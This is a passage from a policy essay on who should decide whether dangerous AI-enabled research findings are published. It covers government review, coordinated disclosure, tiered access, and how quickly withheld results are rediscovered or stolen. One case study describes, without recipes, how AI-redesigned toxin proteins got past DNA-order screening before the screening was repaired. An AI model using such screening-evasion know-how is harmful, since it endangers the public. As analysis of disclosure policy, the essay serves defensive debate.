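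Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for detecting secret projects. He suggests rewards modeled on an American program for reporting securities fraud, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, search their computers and run sting operations. A sudden improvement in a company's models could prompt an investigation, although it would not prove that anyone had broken the rules.

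Small experiments would be the hardest to find. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. Researchers usually need far more computing power to learn whether an idea works in a large model, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the research at that stage. If AI systems do most of the research in the future, inspectors could no longer count on human employees to report it.

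He expects much of the effect to come from the threat of punishment, and guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative.

### The legal and political obstacles to the widest version

An American law of this kind would face a much harder test in court than a law on cipher attacks. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model, which would let agencies classify AI research even if private scientists did it. They accept that courts would treat this as a prior restraint and require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Commercial research might get somewhat less protection than academic work.

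The government would struggle to show that the harm was direct. Unlike a cipher attack, a better training method becomes dangerous only if someone uses it to train a very large model and then loses control of that model. Supporters of review would answer that by the time the harm looked immediate, it would be too late to stop. That is a serious argument for acting early, but to accept it, judges would have to relax the requirement that has protected authors since the Pentagon Papers case.

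Congress would also have to authorize the scheme clearly, because courts now expect explicit permission before an agency makes rules of such economic and political importance. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for AI. An international agreement would not remove the constitutional problem, since a treaty can't give the government powers that the Constitution forbids.

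Even people who fear superintelligence would find it hard to decide which research the government should review. AI safety researchers often train models and improve methods, and a better method for medical imaging might also improve a general model. Reviewers would have to judge what each result could contribute to a superintelligent system, which nobody has built.

Trust may be the greatest obstacle. American companies would have to show unpublished work to a body that China helped run, and Chinese companies would face the same problem in reverse. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Scher adds that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

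The draft's defenders accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse. They also doubt that the United States could achieve much alone, estimating that an American halt might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and offer it as a goal to build toward in stages.

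## The case for review by researchers, companies and conferences

Many researchers and companies accept that publication of some findings should be delayed, but they want the people who do the research, not government officials, to decide which findings to delay and for how long. Those people would ask the government for advice.

Review by researchers, companies and conferences needs no new law. A company can hold back its own paper, and a conference can reject one, without violating the First Amendment. Researchers can also make arrangements with colleagues abroad, over whom American officials usually have no authority.

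In July 2026 Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI model found an attack that would immediately affect systems in use. It thought the answer would need input from academia and industry as well as government.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the people who can repair a weakness about it first and publish after an agreed delay. Software security researchers have worked this way for decades, usually in five steps:

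1. The researchers confirm that the weakness is real, often by writing a program that exploits it.
2. They work out who can repair it and send those people a private report.
3. The two sides settle on a publication date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days.
4. The owners repair the system and send the repair to their users.
5. The researchers publish, usually even if the owners have done nothing.

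The deadline gives owners a reason to hurry. Without it, a company could ignore the report for years while its customers remained at risk.

This procedure works badly for ciphers, because thousands of organizations may have to replace a broken cipher themselves, and researchers can't warn them all in confidence.

### How tiered access works

Under tiered access, authors publish a paper openly but release its sensitive data, code or methods only to vetted people. They sort the material by how much it would help an attacker, then hand the risky part to a custodian. Anyone who wants it must explain who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. If the custodian approves, the applicant signs an agreement not to pass the material on.

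Coordinated disclosure normally ends with the finding made public. Tiered access can last indefinitely, so it suits weaknesses that nobody can fully repair. But a single approved user could leak the files, and American export rules don't treat code shared only with vetted users as published.

### Four findings that researchers held back

The table compares four cases in which researchers or companies delayed a release on their own initiative.

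| Case | Who reviewed it | What they held back | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI and its research partners | The larger versions of the model | Almost nine months | Outsiders released a copy first |
| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | Microsoft, screening companies, biosecurity experts and a journal | The finding, then its riskiest data and code | About two years for the finding, indefinitely for the rest | Companies improved their screening before publication |
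| HAWK attack, July 2026 | Anthropic, outside academics and HAWK's designers, with copies to the government | The attack | Four to eight weeks | The designers withdrew HAWK |
| Lattice results, November 2026 | Anthropic and outside cryptographers, with drafts to the government | Four papers | Two weeks | Experts advised people to keep adopting the affected standards |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

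During the delay, OpenAI gave several outside groups access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed the model's writing, and a center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied whether extremists could adapt the model for propaganda.

Meanwhile, other people were copying the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made a replica and would release it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others about the risks. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, released their own full-sized version. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000, and argued that a model so easy to copy was not worth withholding.

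OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company may have exaggerated the danger, or potential abusers may not yet have learned to use such models. The delay kept a model like GPT-2 from the public for about six months, until outsiders released an equivalent. Anyone can now download far more capable models.

### Proteins that evade DNA screening

Microsoft studied a more serious danger. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and viruses. In 2023 a Microsoft team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz began testing whether AI tools could redesign a harmful protein so that the software no longer recognized it.

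The team used a computer to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and many got past the screening. The researchers did not make any of the toxic variants, so they could not say how many would have worked.

The researchers told the US government and the organizations responsible for screening, and helped to develop better software. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The journal *Science* published the study in October 2025, after the software had been improved.

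The paper explains the weakness, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. The initiative can open the material to everyone if the risk declines.

Of the four cases, this is the best evidence for self-review because the weakness affected a working safeguard and the researchers got it largely repaired before they published. A small number of software suppliers could fix most of the problem, an advantage that researchers who broke a cipher built into payment terminals would not have.

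### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed it to resist quantum computers, and in May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for future standards.

HAWK's public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to work out how HAWK disguised the grid. Two researchers in the Netherlands, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would roughly halve the problem's dimension. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry that made this possible.

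The model took about 60 hours and used roughly $100,000 of computing. On HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a target, the attack reduced the expected work from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. For the weaker of the two versions meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup>, which is still far more work than any attacker could do.

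Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June. On July 28 it announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list and released the full paper and demonstration code. The code works only on HAWK-256, but the paper gives the method for every size. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have repaired it but removed the efficiency that made it attractive.

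Because nobody relied on HAWK, publication put no users at risk, and the delay mainly gave people time to check the result. The delay also meant that other researchers worked without the result. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026), a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, describes a paper that a different team posted on June 25, proposing a much more powerful attack on HAWK. Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred AI prompts trying to make that attack work, and reported on July 5 that one of its assumptions was wrong. By then HAWK's designers already had Anthropic's attack.

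The designers seem to have taken the discovery of a weakness in their cryptographic method well. Léo Ducas, one of them, said that the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). He also thought people had already largely worked out the approach that Claude completed, since a human reached similar results later the same week.

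### The lattice results

Anthropic's November results mattered more because they concerned ciphers that people had already begun to use. One paper described an attack that a future quantum computer could run against the highly regular lattices behind two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three papers strengthened the case for slower ciphers based on less regular lattices, which may give attackers fewer openings.

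*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published everything on November 30. Several of the cryptographers belonged to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which released its own assessment the same day.

The attack is fast only in a theoretical sense. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that a lattice of this kind consists of *k* components, each of size *n*. If *k* stays fixed, the attack's running time grows as *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by increasing *k*, so the discovery does not help much against them. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations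 would be far too few to break their smallest versions.

The panel advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, to choose the highest security level they could manage and to combine ciphers based on different mathematics. It also expected other researchers to improve the attack soon. Publishing therefore carried some risk, but it warned standards bodies while the attack was still useless to criminals.

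It also let people outside the panel take part. The next day, Ryan (2026) wrote *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* for the security company Trail of Bits, stating that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography and advising engineers who use the standards.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on how to disclose a break in a cipher, whom to tell and how to prepare for future breaks. It lists 21 members, most of them at universities in the United States and Europe. They serve in a personal capacity, so their employers are not responsible for their conclusions.

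The panel's independence from AI companies matters because the panel may have to tell one of them to wait, or to publish. Steve Weis, who announced the panel on X, works at Anthropic and co-wrote the HAWK paper, Straznickas and Weis (2026), *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. He said the panel was independent and not an Anthropic group. Its members have strong scientific reputations to protect, and several would probably resign if a company tried to dictate their findings.

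The panel has not yet had a public disagreement with a company. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's lattice attack posed no practical threat. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the panel's website did not explain how the panel would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority. Without such authority, the panel can see only what companies choose to share.

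Even a short confidential review can cause alarm. During the two weeks when only a few people had the lattice papers, newspapers and social media users speculated that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. The announcement of the panel added to the speculation. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) defends the process and blames the commentators for not waiting for the experts. The criticism is fair, but a bank that hears such rumors has to decide, before it has any facts, whether to act. The panel might have done better to publish its procedures before its first case.

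### Review inside companies

Researchers at AI companies usually need their employer's permission to publish. Managers and lawyers check drafts for trade secrets, patentable ideas and dangerous content. Companies rarely publish their detailed rules, so outsiders learn about them mainly when staff talk to reporters.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in the years after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Some said that the company had become reluctant to publish work that helped competitors or showed its Gemini models in a poor light.

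One person told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. Someone close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it regularly published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws. If both accounts are partly right, DeepMind uses the same review process for coordinated disclosure and public relations.

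Critics suspect companies of withholding research for commercial reasons while claiming to do so for safety. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training hardware. The company cited both competition and safety, and readers could not tell how much each had influenced the decision. Google faced a similar complaint in 2020, when Reuters reported that managers had asked researchers to avoid portraying the company's technology negatively in several papers on sensitive topics.

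Saarinen objects to private control as much as to government control. He compares the restrictions on closed American models to the government's efforts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and concludes that "open science needs to resist corporate and government control". On this view, moving the decision from the NSA to an AI company would still let a powerful organization withhold knowledge from professors.

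Supporters can correctly reply that companies have always kept trade secrets and that government review would not make them publish more, but this does not help an outsider judge whether a safety claim is honest. More practically, the Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to report which ciphers they attacked, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would make it harder for a company to hide a successful attack, because it would have to account for the unsuccessful ones too.

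The HAWK and lattice papers are weak evidence that a company will publish against its own interests, because both showed that Claude could do advanced mathematics, which is good advertising. A better test would be a finding that made Anthropic's products look unsafe.

### What conferences require

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried to agree on stronger publication norms. In February 2018, 26 authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which suggested assessing the risks of some AI papers before publication, as computer security and biology researchers sometimes did. In its charter that April, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The debate then turned to an actual model, OpenAI's GPT-2.

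In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and universities, recommended that laboratories consider harmful uses early in a project and that conferences create a separate review process for risky papers.

The main machine learning conferences adopted milder measures:

- NeurIPS made authors discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020 and replaced this with a checklist the next year. The checklist asks whether authors have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. An author who answers "no" does not automatically lose the chance to publish. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the conference's chairs.
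- ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but gives authors a stock sentence to use if they see nothing that needs highlighting.
- ICLR has a code of ethics and encourages authors to add an ethics statement where it is relevant.

Computer security conferences are stricter about disclosure. USENIX Security expects authors who find vulnerabilities to explain what they have done about them, such as telling the manufacturer, and it can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

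The International Association for Cryptologic Research runs the leading cryptography conferences, whose reviewers mainly judge whether a result is new, correct and interesting. Its preprint server, where Anthropic's HAWK paper appeared, gives submissions only a brief editorial check. Neither the conferences nor the server requires authors to get government clearance for their papers.

Conferences also act too late to keep much secret. Many authors post a preprint before the reviewers have finished, so a conference that rejects a dangerous paper denies its authors some prestige but leaves the paper online. Only a check before the preprint is posted could prevent this, and usually only the authors and their employer know the paper exists then.

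### Researchers who ignore the norms

Norms only restrain people who care about them. OpenAI and its allies persuaded Leahy to hold back his copy of GPT-2, but Gokaslan and Cohen disagreed with the policy and had no obligation to follow it. A criminal who finds an attack will not follow a norm of warning its potential victims.

AI systems may weaken these norms further. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that human scientists coordinate partly through social trust, which may not suit AI agents that do research at high speed. A researcher who breaks a promise to delay a paper may lose friends and invitations, but it is unclear what would deter an anonymous user who tells an agent to find an attack and post it.

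Supporters of self-review can point out that American law does not bind most foreign researchers either, so government review would leave much of the same gap. Informal cooperation can also cross borders more easily, as when an American company privately warned HAWK's European designers. If the courts allowed it, a law would still have more power than self-review over an uncooperative author in the United States.

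Researchers can also reduce the reward for publishing first. An author can post a cryptographic fingerprint of a finished paper, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about its contents. If someone else publishes the same result later, the author can release the original and prove that it existed on the earlier date. This would make little difference unless journals and prize committees recognized such claims, and it would not restrain someone who wanted to cause harm.

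### What reviewers outside government don't know

University cryptographers can estimate the resources an attack would require at least as well as most officials can. But without access to secret intelligence, they could approve a paper that any well-informed official would want to delay.

Researchers can consult the government before publishing, as Anthropic did with its HAWK and lattice results and Microsoft did with its protein study. They stay independent as long as they can reject the advice. A company's freedom to do so is doubtful when the adviser also has power over its products. That doubt applies to the decisions Anthropic and OpenAI made in December to withhold more serious weaknesses after consulting officials.

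If the reasons for a delay are classified, officials could give a few outside cryptographers security clearances and brief them, but those cryptographers would probably then have to submit some of their own papers for government review for the rest of their lives. The Cryptography Incident Review Group would also have trouble using such briefings, because it includes members in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France, many of whom probably could not get an American clearance.

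If a paper's authors lack security clearances, an official might be able to tell them only that it should wait six months, and they would have to decide whether to believe that. They might reasonably agree to a short delay on trust, especially if the official promised to return with a reason or drop the request. They would have less reason to accept a second delay without an explanation.

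## Whether withholding a finding keeps it from others

The three views on who should control publication depend partly on the factual question of how long a withheld finding stays secret. An NSA reviewer or a company's own committee gains little by holding back a paper if a rival would find the same attack a week later, but even a slow and clumsy review might be worthwhile if nobody else would find it for ten years.

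### Counting the time gained

Withholding a finding helps until someone who would misuse or publish it discovers it independently, steals it or reconstructs it from hints. In the meantime, people who could have used the paper to repair systems have to work without it. A simple formula compares the two effects:

net benefit = (*h* × *S*) − (*d* × *D*)

*D* is the delay in months, and *S* is the number of those months in which the finding is expected to stay secret. Each month of secrecy prevents harm worth *h*, and each month of delay prevents defensive work worth *d*.

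Suppose a company withholds an attack for 12 months, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that someone dangerous gets hold of it. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The chance that the secret survives the whole year is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28 percent, and the expected number of secret months is:

*S* = (1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>) / 0.1 ≈ 7.2

If each month the attack stays secret prevents $10 million of harm, and each month of delay costs $4 million in defensive work, the company's 12-month delay prevents $72 million of harm on average and costs $48 million, for a net benefit of $24 million. The company would do slightly better to publish after nine months. By then the chance that the attack is still secret has fallen to 39 percent, so a tenth month would prevent only $3.9 million of harm on average and cost $4 million. If the monthly risk of the attack becoming known were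 30 percent instead of 10, the 12-month delay would produce a net loss of about $15 million.

A finding can stay secret even after someone else discovers it. When Anthropic and OpenAI separately found their cipher weaknesses, both withheld the methods, so criminals gained nothing from the second discovery. Private warnings also help, because they let some defenders start work while the attack stays secret. The formula leaves out the worst case, in which a foreign intelligence service obtains the attack and uses it against people who don't know they are vulnerable.

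### Britain's secret head start

The best-known case of a secret discovery that outsiders later repeated is public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a key beforehand, for example by courier. Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas, and the agency classified their work.

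| Idea | GCHQ | Academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The cipher now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

The academics had no access to the British work. The gaps in the table run to the date the academics published, so GCHQ's real lead was somewhat shorter. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was already working on a similar idea in 1974.

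GCHQ kept its papers secret until 1997. For roughly the 20 years before that, secrecy no longer kept the ideas from anyone and mostly hid who had thought of them first. Companies that built products on public-key cryptography gained nothing from Cocks's work.

Some secrets last longer. The method of attack that IBM kept secret in the 1970s stayed hidden until around 1990. But few people outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s, and none of them had an AI model that could work on a problem for hours.

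### Two refutations in one month

In October 2026, two AI companies solved the same famous problem within days of each other. The problem concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting *n* switches on or off to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that even the best method needs 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed number *c* above zero, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard.

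In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced on October 26 that the hypothesis was false. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterward. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input, while producing about 14 million tokens (short pieces of text).

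The October 16 date shows that Anthropic did not copy the algorithm from OpenAI's announcement. If Anthropic had decided that day to keep the algorithm secret, it would have stayed secret for ten days at most. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two academics, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs by October 28. Once a method is public, other specialists can evidently improve the explanation within days.

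Another case came in November with a 1979 conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, which says that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate certain quantities. Anthropic published a proof, and OpenAI published its own a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques look similar, although Anthropic proved a somewhat stronger result. In the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) adds that the proofs differ at some key steps.

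Publication dates can make discoveries look closer together than they were. A company with a finished proof has good reason to release it the same day as a rival, so proofs published a few hours apart may have been finished several weeks apart. Both companies were also working on famous problems with similar models and the same published literature. An obscure cipher in a factory controller would attract less competition, although the ciphers that protect the internet are also famous targets.

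Neither case shows that two groups will find a harmful result at the same time. OpenAI's algorithm would be useless to a criminal because, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it just tries every combination on any input that fits in a real computer's memory.

Repeating such work seems cheap for anyone who has a comparable model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per result was closer to $1,000 to $10,000. That is still trivial for an intelligence agency, whose main expense would be building a comparable model.

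### How often people find the same thing

Historians have long known that people can make the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made this way. But such lists can't show how often this happens, because they leave out discoveries that were made only once.

Studies of software flaws have estimated how often outsiders find the same flaws independently. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND examined about 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. They estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 percent of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws reported in browsers, phones and other widely used software, and put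 the figure at 15 to 20 percent.

The samples may explain much of the difference. The flaws in RAND's study came from professionals who looked for ones that others would miss, while many in the other study came from popular programs that thousands of people were checking. Even the higher estimate is a risk of less than 2 percent a month, far below the 10 percent in the worked example. At those rates, a secret flaw would usually stay secret through a delay of a few months.

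But these studies are from 2017, and AI has since made it much easier to search for flaws. *against credulous ai hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions an independent analysis in which much smaller open-source models found many of the same flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If that holds generally, the 2017 rates are far too low. However, a flaw is easier to find when someone has already said which program contains it, so the result may be better evidence of how quickly people can reconstruct a finding than of how soon they would discover it unaided.

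AI methods have not stayed exclusive for long either. Outsiders copied GPT-2 within about six months. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model with similar results and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

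### Theft and leaks

A withheld finding can still be stolen, even by someone who couldn't have made it independently. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from about 2025, describes a 2023 breach in which an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs. It also cites some experts who think today's commercial security products can't protect an internet-connected system from a determined government.

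Insiders can also steal withheld information. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies.

Companies also leak information by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly included the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a public software package, and people quickly copied it. Material shared with a limited group has leaked as well. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and someone posted them online about a week later.

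Most of these cases involved large files, but a mathematical attack can be much smaller. If the crucial idea is where to look for a hidden symmetry, an employee could remember it and explain it in conversation. A company can make weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network, but this would not stop someone from leaving with a single page of mathematics.

The public record can't show how often theft succeeds. Companies may not notice a good spy, and those that do may not announce it. The NSA gave no figures when it warned in December of foreign spying on AI companies. If officials know of successful thefts, that knowledge would be one of the best reasons to involve them in decisions about delay. They might advise stronger security, or faster publication if an enemy already has the attack, since there would then be little point in hiding it from defenders.

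### The Chinese lag

The gap between American and Chinese AI models roughly indicates how long an American company can expect to be the only one with a discovery. The Cipher Brief cites experts who put Chinese AI 7 to 10 months behind. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

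The lag matters more because Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models. Once such a model can find a particular attack, anyone with enough computing power can use it to do so.

Epoch's figure compares released models, but Anthropic and OpenAI found their cipher weaknesses with unreleased ones. If an American company made a discovery with a new model three months before releasing it, a Chinese rival seven months behind would need about ten months to make the same discovery.

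Several things could shorten that time. A weaker model may succeed if its owner spends more on computing or lets specialists guide it. Outsiders can also reconstruct a secret from public hints, as Howard Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. Newspapers have already given one such hint by pointing to elliptic curves.

Chinese companies can also train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation could help a rival build a model able to find a secret attack, though it would not reveal the attack itself.

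### Who gains from publication

The time gained also depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a finding can be useless to some attackers and already known to others. They use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the group that gains most, people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves.

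Withholding a paper on an attack against a cipher could protect people from groups that could use the attack but not find it themselves. A criminal gang with a few good programmers is probably one such group. The best foreign code-breaking agencies may be able to find the attack alone, so withholding the paper might not stop them, and a pickpocket couldn't use the attack even if the paper were published.

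Each part of a release helps different people. A new insight helps experts who were close to finding it, finished code mainly helps people who couldn't have written their own, and model weights help those who lack the money to train a model. This is a good reason to publish a paper while holding back the code, as tiered access allows.

To judge how much publication would help defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already know about the danger, whether more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it would reach everyone who needs it. The answers differ greatly between fields.

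**Software flaws** are usually better published after a short delay than withheld, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and many devices install it automatically. *Against credulous ai hype* describes a test that shows how much repairs can help. Claude Mythos built a certain kind of attack 72 percent of the time, nearly always using the same two flaws. Without those flaws, which have since been fixed, it fully succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time.

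Pathogens are often at the other extreme. There is no vaccine against HIV, for example, so a paper on how to make such a virus more dangerous could help an attacker immediately, while doctors might have no way to use the warning. The case for publication would be stronger if scientists could develop a treatment in a reasonable time.

**Ciphers** fall between the two. Shevlane and Dafoe do not analyze them, but their questions are easy to apply. The ciphers that quantum computers threaten have good replacements, so the position is better than with HIV, but installing the replacements everywhere is slow, as it is with locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how someone with an ordinary key to one room could work out the master key to the whole building. Owners could fully protect themselves only by replacing the locks, and locksmiths called him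 irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security more often than publishing software flaws does, because AI can exploit social habits. Criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They consider only security, so a paper that reduces it could still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

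They also reject the argument, common among researchers, that someone else will publish soon anyway, because if every group reasons this way, nobody waits. They want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. That is good advice when the other groups are likely to cooperate, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in December, but much less useful if the next group to find the attack works for a foreign intelligence service.

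### Where delay is likely to help

The table applies this evidence to six kinds of finding. The judgments are rough, and a particular case could easily differ.

| Finding | Who might soon have it anyway | What defenders can do during a delay | Is delay likely to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one company's software | Anyone with a good AI model | Write and send out a repair | Yes, for weeks or a few months |
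| Practical attack on a widely used cipher | Rival AI companies and foreign agencies | Replace the cipher | Yes, if its users know that they must replace it |
| Attack that needs a future quantum computer | Other cryptographers | Check the result and adjust standards | Very little |
| Way to get past DNA screening | Other protein designers | Improve the screening software | Yes, until the software is better |
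| Way to make a virus more dangerous | A small number of laboratories | Often very little | Yes, perhaps for years |
| General method for training AI models | Rival companies, within months | Nothing specific | Only for people who want to slow AI progress itself |

The hardest case is a practical attack on a cipher. Replacing the cipher may take five years, while evidence from AI companies suggests that a rival might find the attack within months. Withholding the attack could still help with systems that owners can replace quickly, such as websites and phones, but would do much less for satellites and payment terminals.

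Better data would settle some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI could tell an independent group, such as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, when each found its cipher weaknesses. Long secrecy would look unworkable if the dates were a week apart, but more workable if they were six months apart. Owners of large systems could report each month what share of their equipment still uses a vulnerable cipher, which would show whether defenders were using the delay.

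Companies could also measure the risk of rediscovery directly. Whenever someone releases a strong open-weight model, a company withholding an attack on a cipher could run the model on its own computers, ask it to look for weaknesses in that cipher, and record how far it gets. If the model found the attack without hints, others could soon find it the same way, and the company would have little reason to keep withholding it.

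## Whether reviewers can pick out dangerous papers, and what review costs

Withholding a dangerous paper helps only if someone recognizes the danger before publication. Reviewers may mistakenly clear a paper that helps an attacker or stop one that would have harmed nobody. The closest precedent for reviewing AI papers is the dispute over cryptography in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the NSA tried to identify university research that threatened its work.

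### The 1977 letter

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about a symposium it was planning at Cornell University. He warned that the institute and the researchers who wrote several cryptography papers could face prosecution under export law. Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. Wallerstein reports that Inman, then the agency's director, denied any attempt to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

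Some of the papers came from Martin Hellman's group at Stanford. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the university's lawyers told a graduate student that Stanford would pay a professor's legal costs but might not pay a student's. The student's adviser gave the talk instead. At MIT, the inventors of the RSA cipher held back thousands of copies of their paper for several months while lawyers studied the question. The government prosecuted nobody and no official reviewed any of the papers, but one employee's letter delayed research and changed who presented it.

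The methods that worried Meyer later protected card payments and much of the internet. They also made messages harder for the NSA to read, so a reviewer who blocked them would have served the agency's mission and harmed nearly everyone else. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) reports that Inman came to think he should have worried less about the research and taken more interest in how soon people could use it.

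### Secrecy orders that officials withdrew

The patent office withdrew its 1978 secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device after about two months. Davida's side did not use the formal appeal. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, credited the withdrawal to other action by the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's administration. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, reports that officials called the order a "bureaucratic snafu".

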